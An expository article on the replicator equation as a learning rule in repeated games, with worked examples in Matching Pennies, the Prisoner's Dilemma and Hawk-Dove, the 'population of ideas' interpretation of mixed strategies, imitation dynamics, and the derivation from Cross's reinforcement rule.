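# Replicator dynamics as a learning rule in repeated games: mixed strategies as populations of ideas

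## Repeated play, mixed strategies and the replicator equation

The replicator equation comes from evolutionary game theory, which studies how types of behaviour spread when the success of each depends on how common the others are. It was first used to describe animals that each behave in a fixed way. Animals with more successful behaviours leave more offspring, and the equation gives the rate at which the mix of behaviours changes. The same equation can describe one person who plays a game many times and slowly changes how often they make each move, with the moves taking the place of the animals.

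### Moves, mixtures and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the moves open to each, and a payoff to every player for every combination of moves. Payoffs are numbers that rank outcomes by how much the player values them, so they may already include some concern for the other player, as Sigmund (2011) points out in *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory*. In a repeated game, the same players play a single game, called the stage game, in every round. In the textbook definition, which the lecture chapter *Finitely Repeated Games* follows, the players choose at the same time in each round, know all earlier moves, and collect the sum of their payoffs over all rounds.

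A player who always makes the same move in the stage game has a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each move, that add up to one. Write x = (x₁, …, xₙ) for the first player's list and y = (y₁, …, yₘ) for the second's. With x = (0.8, 0.2), the first player makes move 1 in about four rounds out of five. To show why a player might choose at random, Sigmund recalls an example that the economist Oskar Morgenstern liked to use, in which Professor Moriarty pursues Sherlock Holmes and each man tries to outguess the other. Any public forecast of their moves would give at least one of them a reason to do something else, and the outguessing would never end. John von Neumann had already found that the players can solve this problem by randomising.

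Let aᵢⱼ be the first player's payoff when the first player makes move i and the second makes move j. Against an opponent who mixes according to y, move i has the expected payoff

(Ay)ᵢ = aᵢ₁y₁ + aᵢ₂y₂ + … + aᵢₘyₘ,

which is the average of the payoffs in row i, weighted by how likely the opponent is to make each move. The whole mixed strategy x then earns the average of these expected payoffs, weighted by x itself:

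x·Ay = x₁(Ay)₁ + … + xₙ(Ay)ₙ.

A best reply to y is any strategy x that maximizes x·Ay. A move is dominant if it is strictly better than every other move whatever the opponent does. Few games have a dominant move, but Nash (1950) defined a more general solution in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others, so nobody gains by deviating alone. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium if players may mix.

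If a mixed strategy is a best reply, all the moves it uses must earn the same expected payoff. Otherwise the player could do better by shifting probability from the worse moves to the better ones.

### Three payoff tables

In each cell below, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

In Matching Pennies, a game of pure conflict, each player shows heads or tails. The row player wins if the coins match, and the column player wins if they differ. Sigmund's version, "Odd or Even?", uses one or two fingers instead of coins and swaps the players' roles.

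| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

For every pair of pure strategies, one player would do better by switching, so none is an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads half the time and each has an expected payoff of 0. Against an opponent who plays this way, heads and tails both earn 0, so a player has no reason to prefer the equilibrium mixture to any other.

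In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. In Sigmund's version, each player decides whether to give the other 15 dollars at a cost of 5 dollars to the giver. The payoffs here are different but have the same order.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defection is dominant because it earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore mutual defection, where each player earns 1 instead of the 3 they would each earn if both cooperated.

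The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price developed Hawk-Dove to explain why animals of the same species so often settle disputes by posturing and pushing instead of fighting to the death. A hawk escalates until it wins or is injured. A dove flees as soon as its opponent escalates. Suppose the prize is worth G and an injury reduces the payoff by C. Two hawks are equally likely to win or lose, so each expects (G − C)/2. Two doves expect G/2 each, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets G and the dove gets 0. Setting G = 2 and C = 4 gives this table.

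| | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1, −1 | 2, 0 |
| **Dove** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Here the best reply is to do the opposite of the other player. Hawk against dove and dove against hawk are both equilibria. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each player plays hawk with probability G/C = ½, and both moves earn ½ on average.

### One population

Now imagine a very large population of animals, each of which always makes the same move, and let xᵢ be the fraction that makes move i. The animals meet in random pairs and play a symmetric game, meaning one in which both sides have the same moves and the same payoffs. The Prisoner's Dilemma and Hawk-Dove are symmetric. Matching Pennies is not, since one side wants a match and the other wants a mismatch. An animal of type i meets type j with probability xⱼ, so its expected payoff is (Ax)ᵢ, and the average over the population is x·Ax. The replicator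 equation is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [ (Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax ].

The left side is the rate at which the share of type i changes. The bracket on the right is the payoff of type i minus the average payoff, so the share grows when type i does better than average and shrinks when it does worse. The factor xᵢ makes the change proportional to the current share, as it should be if every animal of type i leaves copies of itself at the same rate. Sigmund admits to an "abuse of notation" here, because x previously stood for one player's mixed strategy and now stands for the make-up of a population in which nobody plays a mixed strategy. The equation can serve as a theory of learning because x has both meanings.

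The equation first appeared in this setting in Taylor and Jonker (1978), *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*. Maynard Smith and Price had defined an evolutionarily stable strategy in 1973, roughly as one that a small group of deviants cannot invade. Biologists had applied the idea to many kinds of animal conflict but lacked a systematic account of how a population moves when it is away from such a state, which Taylor and Jonker set out to supply. They supposed that each individual keeps one pure strategy for life and passes it to its offspring, though they allowed that individuals might also switch to whatever is doing well. According to Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Peter Schuster and Sigmund named it the replicator equation in a 1983 paper, but it had turned up earlier in population genetics and in the study of chemical networks. Hofbauer,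 Schuster and Sigmund (1979), in *A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, had already remarked on the coincidence that the same equation governs both self-organising molecules before life began and the evolution of animal behaviour.

Taylor and Jonker derive the replicator equation by supposing that the number nᵢ of animals of type i grows exponentially at rate rᵢ, so that dnᵢ/dt = rᵢnᵢ. The total N then grows at the average rate r̄. Differentiating the share xᵢ = nᵢ/N gives dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), which becomes the replicator equation if we treat payoffs as growth rates. A type's share can therefore shrink while its numbers grow, if the rest of the population grows faster.

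When there are only two moves, a single number x, the share of move 1, describes the whole population, and the equation simplifies to

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (payoff of move 1 − payoff of move 2).

The factor x(1 − x) is largest at x = 1/2 and zero at x = 0 and x = 1, so for a given difference in payoff, the population changes fastest when it is evenly split and slowly when it is nearly uniform.

### One step by hand

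When 80 percent of a population cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator's expected payoff is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4 and a defector's is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. The population average is 0.8 × 2.4 + 0.2 × 4.2 = 2.76. So the cooperators' share changes at the rate 0.8 × (2.4 − 2.76) = −0.288, and the defectors' share at the rate 0.2 × (4.2 − 2.76) = +0.288. After a tenth of a unit of time, roughly 77.1 percent of the population are cooperators and 22.9 percent are defectors.

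Cooperators are now rarer, which changes the payoffs too, so the next step has to use the new ones. At the new shares, cooperation declines at a rate of about 0.313, a little faster than before. In general, when a fraction x cooperates, the payoff from defection is 1 + x higher than the payoff from cooperation, so dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + x). Cooperation falls fastest when its share is about 58 percent, and more and more slowly as it nears zero.

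### Two populations, or two players

Two people who play each other round after round are not drawing opponents from a common pool, and they may have different payoffs. The version of the equation for this case has a separate set of shares for each side. Let bᵢⱼ be the second player's payoff when the first makes move i and the second makes move j, and let (xB)ⱼ be the expected payoff of the second player's move j against x. Then

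dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [ (Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay ]

dyⱼ/dt = yⱼ [ (xB)ⱼ − x·By ].

Each bracket is still a move's payoff minus an average. Unlike in the one-population equation, the payoffs on each side depend on the other side's mixture, but moves are compared only within a side, so the first player's heads is compared only with the first player's tails. The two sides might be males and females in biology, or buyers and sellers in economics. Nicole, Sollich and Galla (2016), in *Stochastic evolution in populations of ideas*, regard this two-sided form as the one that can naturally be interpreted as learning, with x and y as the changing mixed strategies of two individuals.

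Suppose that the first player in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.3. The first player expects 0.9 from cooperating and 2.2 from defecting, with an average of 1.16, so the first player's probability of cooperating changes at the rate 0.8 × (0.9 − 1.16) = −0.208. The second player expects 2.4 from cooperating and 4.2 from defecting, so the second player's probability of cooperating changes at the rate −0.378. This shift toward defection is faster partly because the second player's opponent cooperates more often, which increases the gain from defecting.

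Matching Pennies needs the two-sided form from the start. If x and y are now the probabilities of heads, the equations become

dx/dt = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1) and dy/dt = −2y(1 − y)(2x − 1).

The matching player shifts towards heads whenever the opponent shows heads more than half the time, and the opponent shifts away from heads whenever the matching player shows heads more than half the time. Neither shifts when both show heads exactly half the time.

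In Hawk-Dove, the choice between the two forms affects which equilibria are possible. Animals in a single population cannot tell who is the "first" player, so only the mixed equilibrium makes sense for them. Two people who know each other can be in an equilibrium where one always escalates and the other always gives way.

### Three elementary properties

**The shares always sum to one.** Summing the right-hand sides of the one-population equation over all moves gives the average payoff minus the average payoff times the sum of the shares. Since the shares sum to one, the total is zero, and whatever one move gains the others lose. This is the reason for subtracting the average. Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund start from the cruder rule that each share grows at a rate equal to its payoff, observe that the shares would then stop summing to one, and subtract the amount needed to prevent this,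 which is the average payoff.

**A share of zero stays zero.** The factor xᵢ multiplies everything on the right, so a move with no share cannot grow, however high its payoff would be. A population made up entirely of cooperators is therefore a rest point of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a state that the equation leaves unchanged, even though a single defector would earn 5 in it. For the same reason, a move with a positive share can shrink towards zero but never gets there in finite time. A learner who starts with no inclination to try a move will never discover that it is good. In what Sigmund calls best reply dynamics, by contrast, players switch directly to the best available move, so a move that nobody has been using can appear.

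**Adding a constant to all payoffs changes nothing.** The constant raises each move's payoff and the average by the same amount, and it cancels in the bracket. It is therefore harmless that Matching Pennies and Hawk-Dove contain negative numbers. A stronger statement holds as well: one may add a different constant to each column of a player's own payoffs, since each column belongs to one move of the opponent and the player cannot affect which column comes up. Subtracting 3 from the cooperate column and 1 from the defect column of the row player's Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs leaves

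| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 2 | 0 |

with exactly the same dynamics. Only differences between moves matter. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a positive number does have an effect, but only on that player's speed.

For any two moves i and j with positive shares, the logarithm of xᵢ/xⱼ changes at a rate equal to the payoff of i minus the payoff of j, because the average payoff cancels.

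This third property depends on time being continuous. Taylor and Jonker also gave a version for separate generations, in which type i's new share is its old share times (1 + its payoff), divided by (1 + the average payoff). In the example with 80 percent cooperators, one generation reduces the cooperators' share to about 72 percent. Adding 10 to every payoff in the table changes the result to about 78 percent, because the differences between types are then small compared with each type's total growth.

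## What it means to treat a mind as a population of ideas

The two-sided replicator equation tracks two lists of shares but does not specify what they are shares of. Biologists treat them as fractions of two populations of animals. In *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, the economists Börgers and Sarin (1997) proposed that they could also describe what goes on in two people's heads. People who make decisions, they wrote, are usually not committed to a single set of ideas, and "several possible ways of behaving are present in their minds simultaneously". Experience determines which get more attention and which get less. They called the contents of such a mind a "population of ideas" and suggested that the way it changes "may be analogous to biological evolution". They proved the narrower result that a learning rule psychologists devised in the 1950s turns into the replicator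 equation when each round changes the player's habits only slightly. This gave them what they called "a non-biological interpretation of evolutionary game theory".

Nicole and colleagues turn the phrase into a definition. Each player's mind holds a mixed population of ideas, and each idea is one of the moves of the stage game. In every round the player pulls out one idea at random and acts on it. An idea that makes up more of the mind comes out more often, so the make-up of the mind is the player's mixed strategy. If sixty of the hundred ideas in someone's mind are "hawk" and forty are "dove", she plays hawk with probability 0.6. Over time, ideas that do well displace ideas that do badly. (The hundred is only for illustration. The replicator equation treats shares as continuous, as if the mind held an unlimited number of ideas, and a mind with a limited number can behave differently.)

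The biological terms translate as follows.

| Population of animals | Mind of one player |
|---|---|
| Type of animal | Move in the stage game |
| Share of the population | Probability of playing the move |
| Fitness, measured in offspring | Payoff, as the player values it |
| Reproduction | Reinforcement, which makes a move more likely after it has done well |
| Meeting an animal from the other population | Playing a round against the opponent |
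| Extinction of a type | A move that the player will never make again |

The match between reproduction and reinforcement is the least obvious. A common type of animal leaves more offspring in total because more animals of that type reproduce. Similarly, a player who follows Cross's rule, the version of the 1950s theory that leads to the replicator equation, reinforces only the moves she makes. A move with probability 0.6 therefore gets a chance of reinforcement three times as often as a move with probability 0.2, which is why the equation contains the factor xᵢ.

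The player need not know that she has a mixed strategy, or want one. The ideas also need not be moves. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026), for instance, treats the shares as degrees of belief in rival hypotheses.

### Other things a mixed strategy could be

Game theorists already had several accounts of what it means to play hawk with probability one half, and these accounts differ on where that probability is located.

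In the story of Holmes and Moriarty, the player randomizes deliberately. She works out that she must be unpredictable, chooses her probabilities, and tosses a coin or does something equivalent. This account has two well-known weaknesses. People seldom seem to toss coins over their decisions, and, as in Matching Pennies, a mixed equilibrium gives the player no reason of her own to use its probabilities. Treating her mind as a population of ideas avoids both problems, because her probabilities result from past rounds and she doesn't have to choose them. However, they are not guaranteed to be equilibrium probabilities.

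John Nash offered a different account in his 1950 doctoral thesis, under the name "mass action". Each position in the game has a large population of participants. One participant is drawn at random from each population to play, and the participants gradually learn from experience which moves do well. A one-half probability of hawk then means that half of the people who might fill the position play hawk. A few pages later, Nash gives a second interpretation, based on what rational players would predict about each other. Harold Kuhn writes in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) that neither interpretation appears in anything else Nash published, although both became very influential.

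In *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, Harsanyi (1973) removed the coin flip in a different way. Suppose each player in a Hawk-Dove game gets a small private bonus for playing hawk, because of mood or some other circumstance the opponent cannot see, and every bonus between 0 and 0.2 is equally likely. Each player then has a definite best move: hawk if the bonus exceeds a certain cutoff, and dove if it does not. With the payoffs from the earlier table, the cutoff in the symmetric equilibrium is about 0.09, and each player plays hawk about 54.5 percent of the time. If the largest possible bonus is only 0.02, each plays hawk about 50.5 percent of the time, and as the bonuses shrink to zero, the frequency approaches the one half of the original mixed equilibrium. Game Theory 101's *The Purification Theorem* explains that almost every mixed equilibrium is the limit of definite choices of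 this kind. The randomness comes from the players' circumstances, so a player who got the same bonus tomorrow would make the same move, whereas a player with a mind full of competing ideas might not.

A mixed strategy can also describe other people's uncertainty about what a player will do. The encyclopedia article *Game Theory* includes in Nash equilibrium the requirement that each player's beliefs about the others' choices be correct. If the probabilities describe those beliefs, the player herself may already have chosen her move. A probability of one half then measures her opponent's uncertainty, and it would change if the opponent learned something about her choice, even if nothing changed in her. On the population-of-ideas reading, x belongs to the player who makes the move, and it changes when her own moves turn out well or badly.

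### How a crowd arrives at the same equation

Nash's mass action is the account most easily confused with learning in a single mind, because a crowd of people who copy one another can follow the same equation.

Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, considered people who repeatedly choose among actions with uncertain payoffs. After each round, each person sees the action and payoff of one other person and remembers nothing from before that round. Schlag asked which rules for switching never lower a person's expected payoff, whatever the payoffs of the actions. Under every such rule, a person either keeps her action or copies the one she has just seen. The best of these rules is to ignore anyone who did worse and copy anyone who did better with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff.

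The replicator equation follows in a few lines. Let x be the share of the crowd that plays move 1, and let Δ be the largest possible gap between a payoff from move 1 and a payoff from move 2. At each step chance picks one person to reconsider and another to serve as the model. The two use different moves in either of two ways, each with probability x(1 − x): the reviser plays move 1 and the model move 2, or the other way round. Suppose the user of move 1 has just earned f₁ and the user of move 2 has just earned f₂. If f₁ is larger, move 1 can gain a follower, with probability (f₁ − f₂)/Δ, and cannot lose one. If f₂ is larger, move 1 can lose a follower, with probability (f₂ − f₁)/Δ. In both cases the expected net gain for move 1 is (f₁ − f₂)/Δ. Averaging over everybody's luck replaces the two payoffs with the expected payoffs π₁ and π₂:

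dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π₁ − π₂)/Δ.

This is the replicator equation for two moves, slowed down by the factor 1/Δ. This form of the proof comes from Fontanari's (2024) *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*. An earlier derivation assumed that people compare their average payoffs over many games and sometimes copy someone who is doing worse. Fontanari shows that neither assumption is necessary.

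We can check the rule on Hawk-Dove with 60 percent hawks, where Δ is 2. A hawk has just earned −1 with probability 0.6 or 2 with probability 0.4, and a dove has just earned 0 with probability 0.6 or 1 with probability 0.4. Averaged over the four combinations of payoffs, a hawk who looks at a dove switches with probability 0.42, and a dove who looks at a hawk switches with probability 0.32. The net flow from hawk to dove is therefore 0.10 per pair, which equals the difference between the expected payoffs (0.4 for doves and 0.2 for hawks) divided by Δ.

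The probability of copying must be proportional to the payoff difference, because the derivation needs the average of the differences to equal the difference of the averages. Fontanari points out that a popular alternative, in which the probability follows an S-shaped curve, does not produce the replicator equation. A simpler rule, "copy anyone who did better", can lead a crowd toward the worse action. Suppose payoffs range from 0 to 10. A safe action always pays 3, and a risky one pays 10 two times in five and otherwise nothing, for an average of 4. The risky action does worse than the safe one three times in five, so under the simple rule the crowd drifts to the safe action. Under proportional imitation, users of the safe action who see the risky one switch with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and users of the risky action who see the safe one switch with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so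 the crowd drifts to the risky action. Schlag used a gamble of this type to show that the simple rule fails his test.

Other imitation rules also lead a population to follow the replicator equation, including one in which people don't compare themselves with anyone. In a model that Cabrales (2000) analyses in *Stochastic Replicator Dynamics*, people keep their move as long as its payoff, plus some private luck, reaches a fixed standard. When it falls short, they adopt a move with probability equal to its share of the population.

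All these results concern averages and require many people. Schlag proves that, over any fixed number of rounds, a large enough crowd stays close to a step-by-step version of the equation with high probability. In *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, Benaïm and Weibull (2003) prove for a broad class of such processes that the probability of straying more than a given distance from the smooth path over a fixed period falls exponentially with the number of people. The textbook *agent based evolutionary game dynamics* adds the condition that people should revise their moves only rarely.

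Schlag also considers two populations in which people play against members of the other population but copy only members of their own. The result is a discrete-time version of the two-population replicator equation, so the model is formally indistinguishable from one of two learning minds.

Yet no member of these crowds has a mixed strategy, and an imitator who changes her mind goes from never playing hawk to always playing it. She also needs to see how someone else in her position has fared, and a game between just two people has no such person. In a crowd, good and bad luck averages out across many people at once, but a single learner's luck averages out only over many rounds. If half the players play hawk, an imitator who reviews her move only now and then will play long runs of hawk and long runs of dove. A learner whose probability of playing hawk is one half will instead switch irregularly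 from one round to the next.

Evidence on whether people imitate in this way is mixed. Schlag reports that in experiments by Marcin Malawski, with two groups of players matched at random, over 30 percent switched to actions other than the one they had just observed, which is incompatible with pure imitation. When Malawski and Schlag later reexamined the data informally, they found that the difference between a player's own payoff and the observed one did influence switching.

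When the players in a population are themselves learners, each one can be treated as a population of ideas. Lahkar and Seymour (2013) study this case in *Reinforcement learning in population games*, where every player adjusts a mixed strategy by Cross's rule. A single list of strategy shares can't describe such a population, because players may hold different mixed strategies. Lahkar and Seymour derive an equation for how the distribution of mixed strategies across players changes. The ordinary replicator equation is the special case in which everyone starts with the same mixed strategy.

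### One population and two minds in Hawk-Dove

In Hawk-Dove, a crowd and a pair of learners can start with the same probabilities and end up with different ones. With the payoffs used earlier, hawk earns 1 − 2y more than dove against an opponent who plays hawk with probability y.

In one population of players, the opponents come from the same crowd, so y is x itself and there is one equation:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x).

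The share of hawks falls when it is above half and rises when it is below half, so any population that starts mixed settles at half hawks.

Two people who learn from playing each other need two equations:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x).

The point x = y = ½ is still a rest point, but it is now a saddle, so trajectories approach it from some directions and leave it in others. Near it, the average of x and y returns to one half, while any difference between them grows. If the first player starts at x = 0.6 and the second at y = 0.4, the first faces a fairly peaceful opponent and does better with hawk, so x rises. The second faces a fairly aggressive opponent and does better with dove, so y falls. The rise in x makes dove even better for the second player, and the fall in y makes hawk even better for the first.

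| Time | One population, share of hawks | First mind, probability of hawk | Second mind, probability of hawk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

One player ends up as the hawk, with 2 per round, and the other as the dove, with nothing. The player who was more aggressive at the start becomes the hawk, at least when both learn at the same speed. From x = 0.9 and y = 0.8, both players at first become more peaceful, but the second player's probability drops faster and the first player's eventually rises again. The two reach half and half only if they start with exactly equal probabilities, because their probabilities then stay equal and the two equations reduce to the single one. Real learners have uneven luck, and even a small difference between their probabilities would separate them.

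Nicole and colleagues find the same contrast more generally. Their one-population "coexistence" games have a stable mixture in the interior. In their "hyperbolic" game for two learners, the interior rest point is a saddle and the two stable states are opposite corners. Hawk-Dove with two learners is of this type.

The one-population equation is wrong as a model of one mind because it has the ideas in that mind play against each other. In a single population of animals, every other animal is both a competitor for a place in the next generation and a possible opponent in a fight. For ideas, the competitors are in one player's mind and the opponents are in the other's. The "hawk" and "dove" in my mind compete to guide my next move, but the payoff of each depends on my opponent's move, which comes from my opponent's mind. Nicole and colleagues build this into their model by taking two ideas from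 one player's mind, letting both play against the same idea from the other player's mind, and comparing the results.

Suppose that the opponent always escalates. Dove then earns 0 and hawk earns −1, so a learner who responds to the actual opponent shifts towards dove. If her ideas played against each other instead, the payoffs she learned from would depend on her own mixture and not on the opponent's play. She would settle at half hawk and lose half a point per round on average.

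*On Passivity, Reinforcement Learning and Higher-Order Learning in Multi-Agent Finite Games* (2018) makes the same identification for games with several players, with one population for each player. It also pairs the one-population case with a single learner who plays "against nature". That pairing makes sense if the learner's own habits affect what her moves earn. The one-population equation roughly describes someone who divides her time between two fishing ponds, each of which yields less the more she visits it, but it does not describe a person playing against an opponent.

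### Objections to the analogy

Animals pass on their behaviour to offspring, but nothing in a mind visibly copies itself. The philosopher Grüne-Yanoff (2013) argues in *Models of Mechanisms* that this difference matters more than users of the replicator equation admit. A learner adjusts her strategy, and nobody inherits it. The payoffs that drive the adjustment are her own evaluations of what happened, whereas in biology they are numbers of offspring. She also has to recognise which move she made and connect it with its result, while natural selection can act on an animal's strategy without the animal identifying it. Grüne-Yanoff concludes that biology and learning share an equation but not a mechanism, and he compares the equation to the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. The shared equation is therefore not evidence that the two processes work alike.

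One reply is that the replicator equation does not require copying. It requires only that a share grow in proportion to its size and its payoff advantage over the average. If a mind meets that requirement, whatever follows from the equation alone, such as the location of its rest points, holds for the mind as well as for animals. This seems right, and Börgers and Sarin claimed no more than an analogy. But it gives no reason to expect minds to meet the requirement. When payoffs are offspring, growth in proportion to payoff follows almost automatically. For a learner, it depends on the learning rule she uses, and Grüne-Yanoff stresses that other, equally plausible rules lead to different dynamics.

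Random shocks can also make the biological and learning versions of the dynamics differ. Cabrales considers shocks, such as swings in demand, that affect everyone who uses the same move. He derives the dynamics once from reproduction and once from people who abandon unsatisfactory moves. The two derivations give the same equation without shocks, but with shocks they differ by a term that depends on the size of the shocks. This difference does not alter his main results.

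Another of Grüne-Yanoff's objections applies to imitation between people but not to a population of ideas. To imitate in proportion to payoff differences, people must compare their own payoffs with those of others. If payoffs measure how much a person values an outcome, it is unclear what it means for one person's 3 to be less than another's 4. This problem doesn't arise within a single mind, because the payoffs being compared belong to the same person.

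A different objection is that the population can never gain a new idea. A share of zero stays at zero. Cabrales explains that this holds in a population of players because nobody can inherit or imitate a strategy that no one uses. Theorists commonly deal with this by assuming that every action is in use at the start. *Why Learning Doesnt Add Up*, for example, considers only such starting points. This is reasonable for a stage game, since the rules list the moves and a player of Hawk-Dove presumably has some inclination to each. Rarity by itself does little harm. With two moves and a constant payoff advantage of 1, an idea that starts at one in a thousand reaches one half after about 7 units of time, and one that starts at one in a million takes about 14.

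Where this assumption is too strong, modellers usually add an outside source of novelty. Cabrales continually replaces part of each population with newcomers who choose at random. In a mind, occasional experimentation could have the same effect, and so could forgetting, which pulls the probabilities back towards an even mixture. These additions change the equation, but they can only bring back moves that were on the original list, not invent new ones. This is a serious limitation if ideas are whole strategies for the repeated game, because there are far too many for anyone to start out with all of them.

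A last objection is that x may not correspond to anything in the mind. Nobody feels a probability of 0.6, for example. One answer is that x is a disposition, like a coin's chance of landing heads, which is a fact about the coin but is not written anywhere on it. Some learning rules offer a more concrete answer, in which the player stores a score for each move and the scores determine her probabilities, so the mind needs to contain only the scores. Either way, x can be tested by checking whether hawk becomes a little more frequent after it has earned a high payoff.

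How often a person plays each move does not show whether they are randomizing. Someone who repeats a cycle of three hawks and two doves plays hawk 60 percent of the time without any randomness, and an attentive opponent could exploit the pattern. Group averages are even less informative. If a group plays hawk half the time, each member may be playing hawk with probability one half, or half the members may always play hawk and the other half always play dove. Telling these cases apart requires a record of each person's moves.

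## Learning from one's own payoffs: how Cross's rule becomes the replicator equation

After each round, the player becomes slightly more likely to repeat the move she just made, and the better it paid, the larger the shift. On average, this simple habit changes her strategy in the same way as the replicator equation. She doesn't need to know what each of her moves earns or how it compares with the rest, although the equation seems to require this.

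### From the law of effect to Cross's rule

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described this habit at the end of the nineteenth century, after experiments on how animals learn to act for a reward. Under his law of effect, a response becomes more likely to recur in the same situation if satisfaction follows it, and less likely if discomfort does. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, he added, "the greater the strengthening or weakening of the bond" between situation and response. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, quote the law and count it among the most robust findings in the experimental psychology of learning.

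Thorndike's law gives the direction of learning but not the amount. Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller made it quantitative in a 1951 article and a 1955 book, *Stochastic Models for Learning*. In their theory, a person or animal makes each response with some probability, and the result of each trial moves the probability of the response made part of the way towards one or towards zero.

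The economist John Cross took up the theory in 1973. He considered the case in which every outcome encourages the move that led to it, and outcomes differ only in how much. Suppose that a player makes a move that had probability p and receives a payoff u between 0 and 1. Under Cross's rule,

the probability of the move she made rises from p to p + θu(1 − p),

the probability of every other move falls from q to q − θuq.

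When a move played with probability p earns payoff u, the rule raises p by θu(1 − p), where the step size θ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With p = 0.6, θ = 0.1 and the maximum payoff of 1, p rises by a tenth of the remaining 0.4, to 0.64. The other moves each lose a tenth of their probability, 0.04 in total, so the probabilities still sum to one. A payoff of 0 leaves the probabilities unchanged.

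Under Cross's rule, the player stores only her current mixed strategy. *Adaptive Learning in Large Populations* (Perepelitsa, 2019) contrasts this with a rule that Harley proposed for animals in 1981, in which the player keeps a running total of what each move has earned and plays each move in proportion to its total. Both rules formalise the law of effect, but under Cross's rule the payoff changes the probability directly.

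### The expected change in one round

Let x be the player's mixed strategy and y her opponent's, and suppose they draw their moves independently in each round. The expected change in xᵢ has two parts.

With probability xᵢ she makes move i. Her expected payoff is then (Ay)ᵢ, so xᵢ rises by θ(Ay)ᵢ(1 − xᵢ) on average. With probability xₖ she makes some other move k. Her expected payoff is then (Ay)ₖ, and xᵢ falls by θ(Ay)ₖxᵢ on average. Weighting each case by its probability, and letting Σ run over all moves k other than i, we get

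expected change in xᵢ = xᵢ · θ(Ay)ᵢ(1 − xᵢ) − Σ xₖ · θ(Ay)ₖxᵢ.

Every term contains θ and xᵢ, which can go outside:

= θxᵢ [ (Ay)ᵢ(1 − xᵢ) − Σ xₖ(Ay)ₖ ]

= θxᵢ [ (Ay)ᵢ − xᵢ(Ay)ᵢ − Σ xₖ(Ay)ₖ ].

The last two terms in the bracket add up the payoffs of all the moves, move i included, each weighted by its probability. That sum is the average payoff, so

expected change in xᵢ = θxᵢ [ (Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay ].

This is the right-hand side of the replicator equation multiplied by θ.

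The player never calculates the average payoff. It appears in the formula because the probabilities must sum to one. Whenever another move earns a positive payoff, it takes probability away from move i, and the total of these losses depends on how well the player does overall. A move with a below-average payoff still gains probability each time she plays it and earns a positive payoff, but on average it loses more than this when she plays other moves.

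The formula also implies that a learner can expect to improve against an opponent who does not change. The expected increase in her average payoff in one round is θ times the variance of the moves' expected payoffs, with each move weighted by its probability. This is never negative, and it is zero only if all the moves she uses are equally good. Börgers, Morales and Sarin (2004), in *Expedient and Monotone Learning Rules*, asked which rules guarantee this kind of improvement to a decision maker with very little information. Many rules do, and all of them are related to the replicator equation, so the link is not unique to Cross's formula. However, the result applies to a fixed environment and does not guarantee improvement when the opponent is also adapting.

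### A check in Matching Pennies

Cross's rule cannot handle the payoffs of −1 in the Matching Pennies table, so this example uses a payoff of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. It also assumes that θ = 0.1, that the matching player shows heads with probability 0.6, and that the opponent shows heads with probability 0.3. There are four possible outcomes.

| Matching player | Opponent | Probability | Matching player's payoff | Change in her probability of heads | Probability × change |
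|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 0.18 | 1 | +0.04 | +0.0072 |
| Heads | Tails | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Heads | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Tails | 0.28 | 1 | −0.06 | −0.0168 |

The last column sums to −0.0096. Heads earns 0.3 on average and tails 0.7, so her average payoff is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46, and the formula also gives 0.1 × 0.6 × (0.3 − 0.46) = −0.0096.

The same calculation for the opponent, who wins when the coins differ, gives an expected change of −0.0042 in the probability of heads. Only the winner learns in each round, because the loser's payoff of 0 leaves the loser's probabilities unchanged.

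None of the four outcomes produces a change of −0.0096. The most likely result, with probability 0.54, is that the matching player's probabilities do not change.

### The Börgers-Sarin theorem

Börgers and Sarin proved that when players learn in small steps, their mixed strategies at any fixed time are likely to be close to where the expected changes would have taken them. In their theorem, two players with given starting mixed strategies repeatedly play a game with payoffs between 0 and 1, and both follow Cross's rule with step size θ. Each round counts as θ units of time, so a fixed length of time T contains T/θ rounds. As θ shrinks towards zero, the probability that the players' mixed strategies at time T differ from the solution of the two-sided replicator equation by more than any given margin goes to zero.

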